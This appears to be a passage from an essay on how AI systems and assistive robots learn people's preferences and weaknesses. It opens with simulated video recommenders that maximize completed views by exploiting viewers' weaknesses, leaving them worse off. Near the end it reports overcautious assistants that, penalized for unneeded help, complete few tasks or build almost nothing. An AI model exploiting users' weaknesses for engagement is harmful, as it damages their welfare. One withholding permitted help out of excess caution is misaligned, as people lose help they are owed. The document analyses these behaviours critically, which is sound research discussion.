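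probability of watching to the end = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

value to the user = 10 − 100 × Δ_R²,

where a value of zero means that she would have been just as well off doing something else.

Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.75. It is worth 5 to the viewer, and she has a 45% chance of finishing it. A second video has Δ_R² = Δ_p² = 0.15. It is worth −5 to her, but she has a 74% chance of finishing it because it exploits her weaknesses better. A service that chooses videos to maximize completed views picks the second.

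Averaged over 150 simulated users, a service designed to maximize views, with data on both preferences and weaknesses, got people to finish 77% of its videos and left them with a value of about −2.4. When a service with the same data chose the videos people would like best, they finished 46% and got a value of about +3. Among the services designed to maximize views, the one that started with only preferences did the least harm at first, but did more as it learned people's weaknesses. The one that started with weaknesses did the most harm at first, then less as it learned preferences.

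Some of these results depend on numbers the researchers chose. An average value of −2.4 implies that Δ_R² was about 0.12 or 0.13. If the formula multiplied Δ_R² by 50 instead of 100, the same videos would leave users better off by roughly 3 or 4 points. Users would still do better with the service that put their preferences first, so that comparison depends less on the multiplier than the claim of overall harm does. In the model, likes and weaknesses also have equal influence over what people watch, and users never become suspicious or leave. Real people might do both, although Gorman and Armstrong point out that exploitation could also harm people in ways the model leaves out.

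A more basic problem is that the first of the two services with complete knowledge harmed people, even though that knowledge included what they like. The two services differed only in their objective. So learning preferences protects people only if the system also acts on those preferences.

The distinction between errors and preferences may matter less for influence than the argument suggests. The green block is the better option for the tired person once she counts the effort, so she isn't making a mistake by taking it. But the robot has still left her worse off than if it had put the other block beside her. Similarly, RILI used predictions of tag players' behaviour to lead them to places where they were easier to catch, without a separate model of their errors.

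Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning people's values directly is better than learning their biases and deducing their values from behaviour. That would be safer if a direct method were available. But a robot that has only the record of block choices must know about the tired person's effort before it can work out that she would like the far block. The same knowledge would let another robot steer her towards green, so withholding it from robots would prevent some help as well as some exploitation.

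### What the remedies cost

A robot can estimate separately what a person can do and what she is trying to achieve. In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated household robot to do this and to help only with steps the person could not manage. If she was heating a potato and couldn't open the microwave, the robot would open it and leave the rest to her. Removing the capability estimate from a basic version of the robot lowered the share of completed tasks from 42% to 37%.

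That rule would fail the tired person at the table. She can carry the far block and sometimes does, so the robot would leave it to her, even though she would like help. A robot also needs to know which jobs people want to do themselves. In *Older Adults' Task Preferences for Robot Assistance in the Home* (2023), one man did not want a robot to feed his dog because feeding it was "my social interaction". Some participants would let a robot chop vegetables but not decide what to cook. Cao and colleagues represented people's feelings with a fixed penalty for unnecessary help, and their simulated people could not disagree with it.

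Asking is more direct, and we can estimate when it is worthwhile. Let p be the probability that the robot's partner is the tired person who wants the far block. Carrying the near block loses 4p on average, and carrying the far block loses 1.4(1 − p), so the far block is the better guess whenever p is above 26%. When p is 50%, carrying the far block loses 0.7 on average, so a question with a reliable answer is worth asking only if interrupting her loses less than 0.7. A question is never worth more than about 1 unit per round here, although one answer might serve for many rounds.

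Offers of help can be unwelcome too. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), people expressed strong interest in a robot that offered help unprompted. But six said help offered too quickly could be annoying and make the work less efficient, and one thought an expert would want the robot to wait. Seven preferred hints, such as having the robot point out the right piece, over complete help.

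When the estimates of ability and preference conflict, a cautious robot could take a step that is easy to undo, such as putting the far block beside the near one. But too much caution can make a robot useless. Cao and colleagues gave their robot 20 points for completing one of the person's steps and took away 30 if she could have done it herself. The robot and the person together completed only 18% of tasks when this penalty applied from the start of training, but 48% when it began after the robot had learned to help. The simpler learning method in Laidlaw and colleagues' game had a similar problem. Misplaced blocks reduced the score, so the assistant learned to build almost nothing.

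A robot has less need to guess right the first time if people can correct it. *How to be Helpful?* (2017) told participants to prefer that the robot not hold parts while they screwed them together, and to send an error signal if it did. Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant could learn from an ordinary action. When it built a wall too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

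Corrections work less well when the robot's help is merely adequate. If it keeps bringing the tired person the near block, she gets something worth 6 for no effort and may never complain. Over 20 rounds she would get 80 units less than if it had brought the far block each time, and the robot would have no sign that anything was wrong. Like the car that always waited, it has to try something else to find out. If she prefers the near block, she loses at most 1.4 units when the robot brings the far one once, and less if she can easily swap them.
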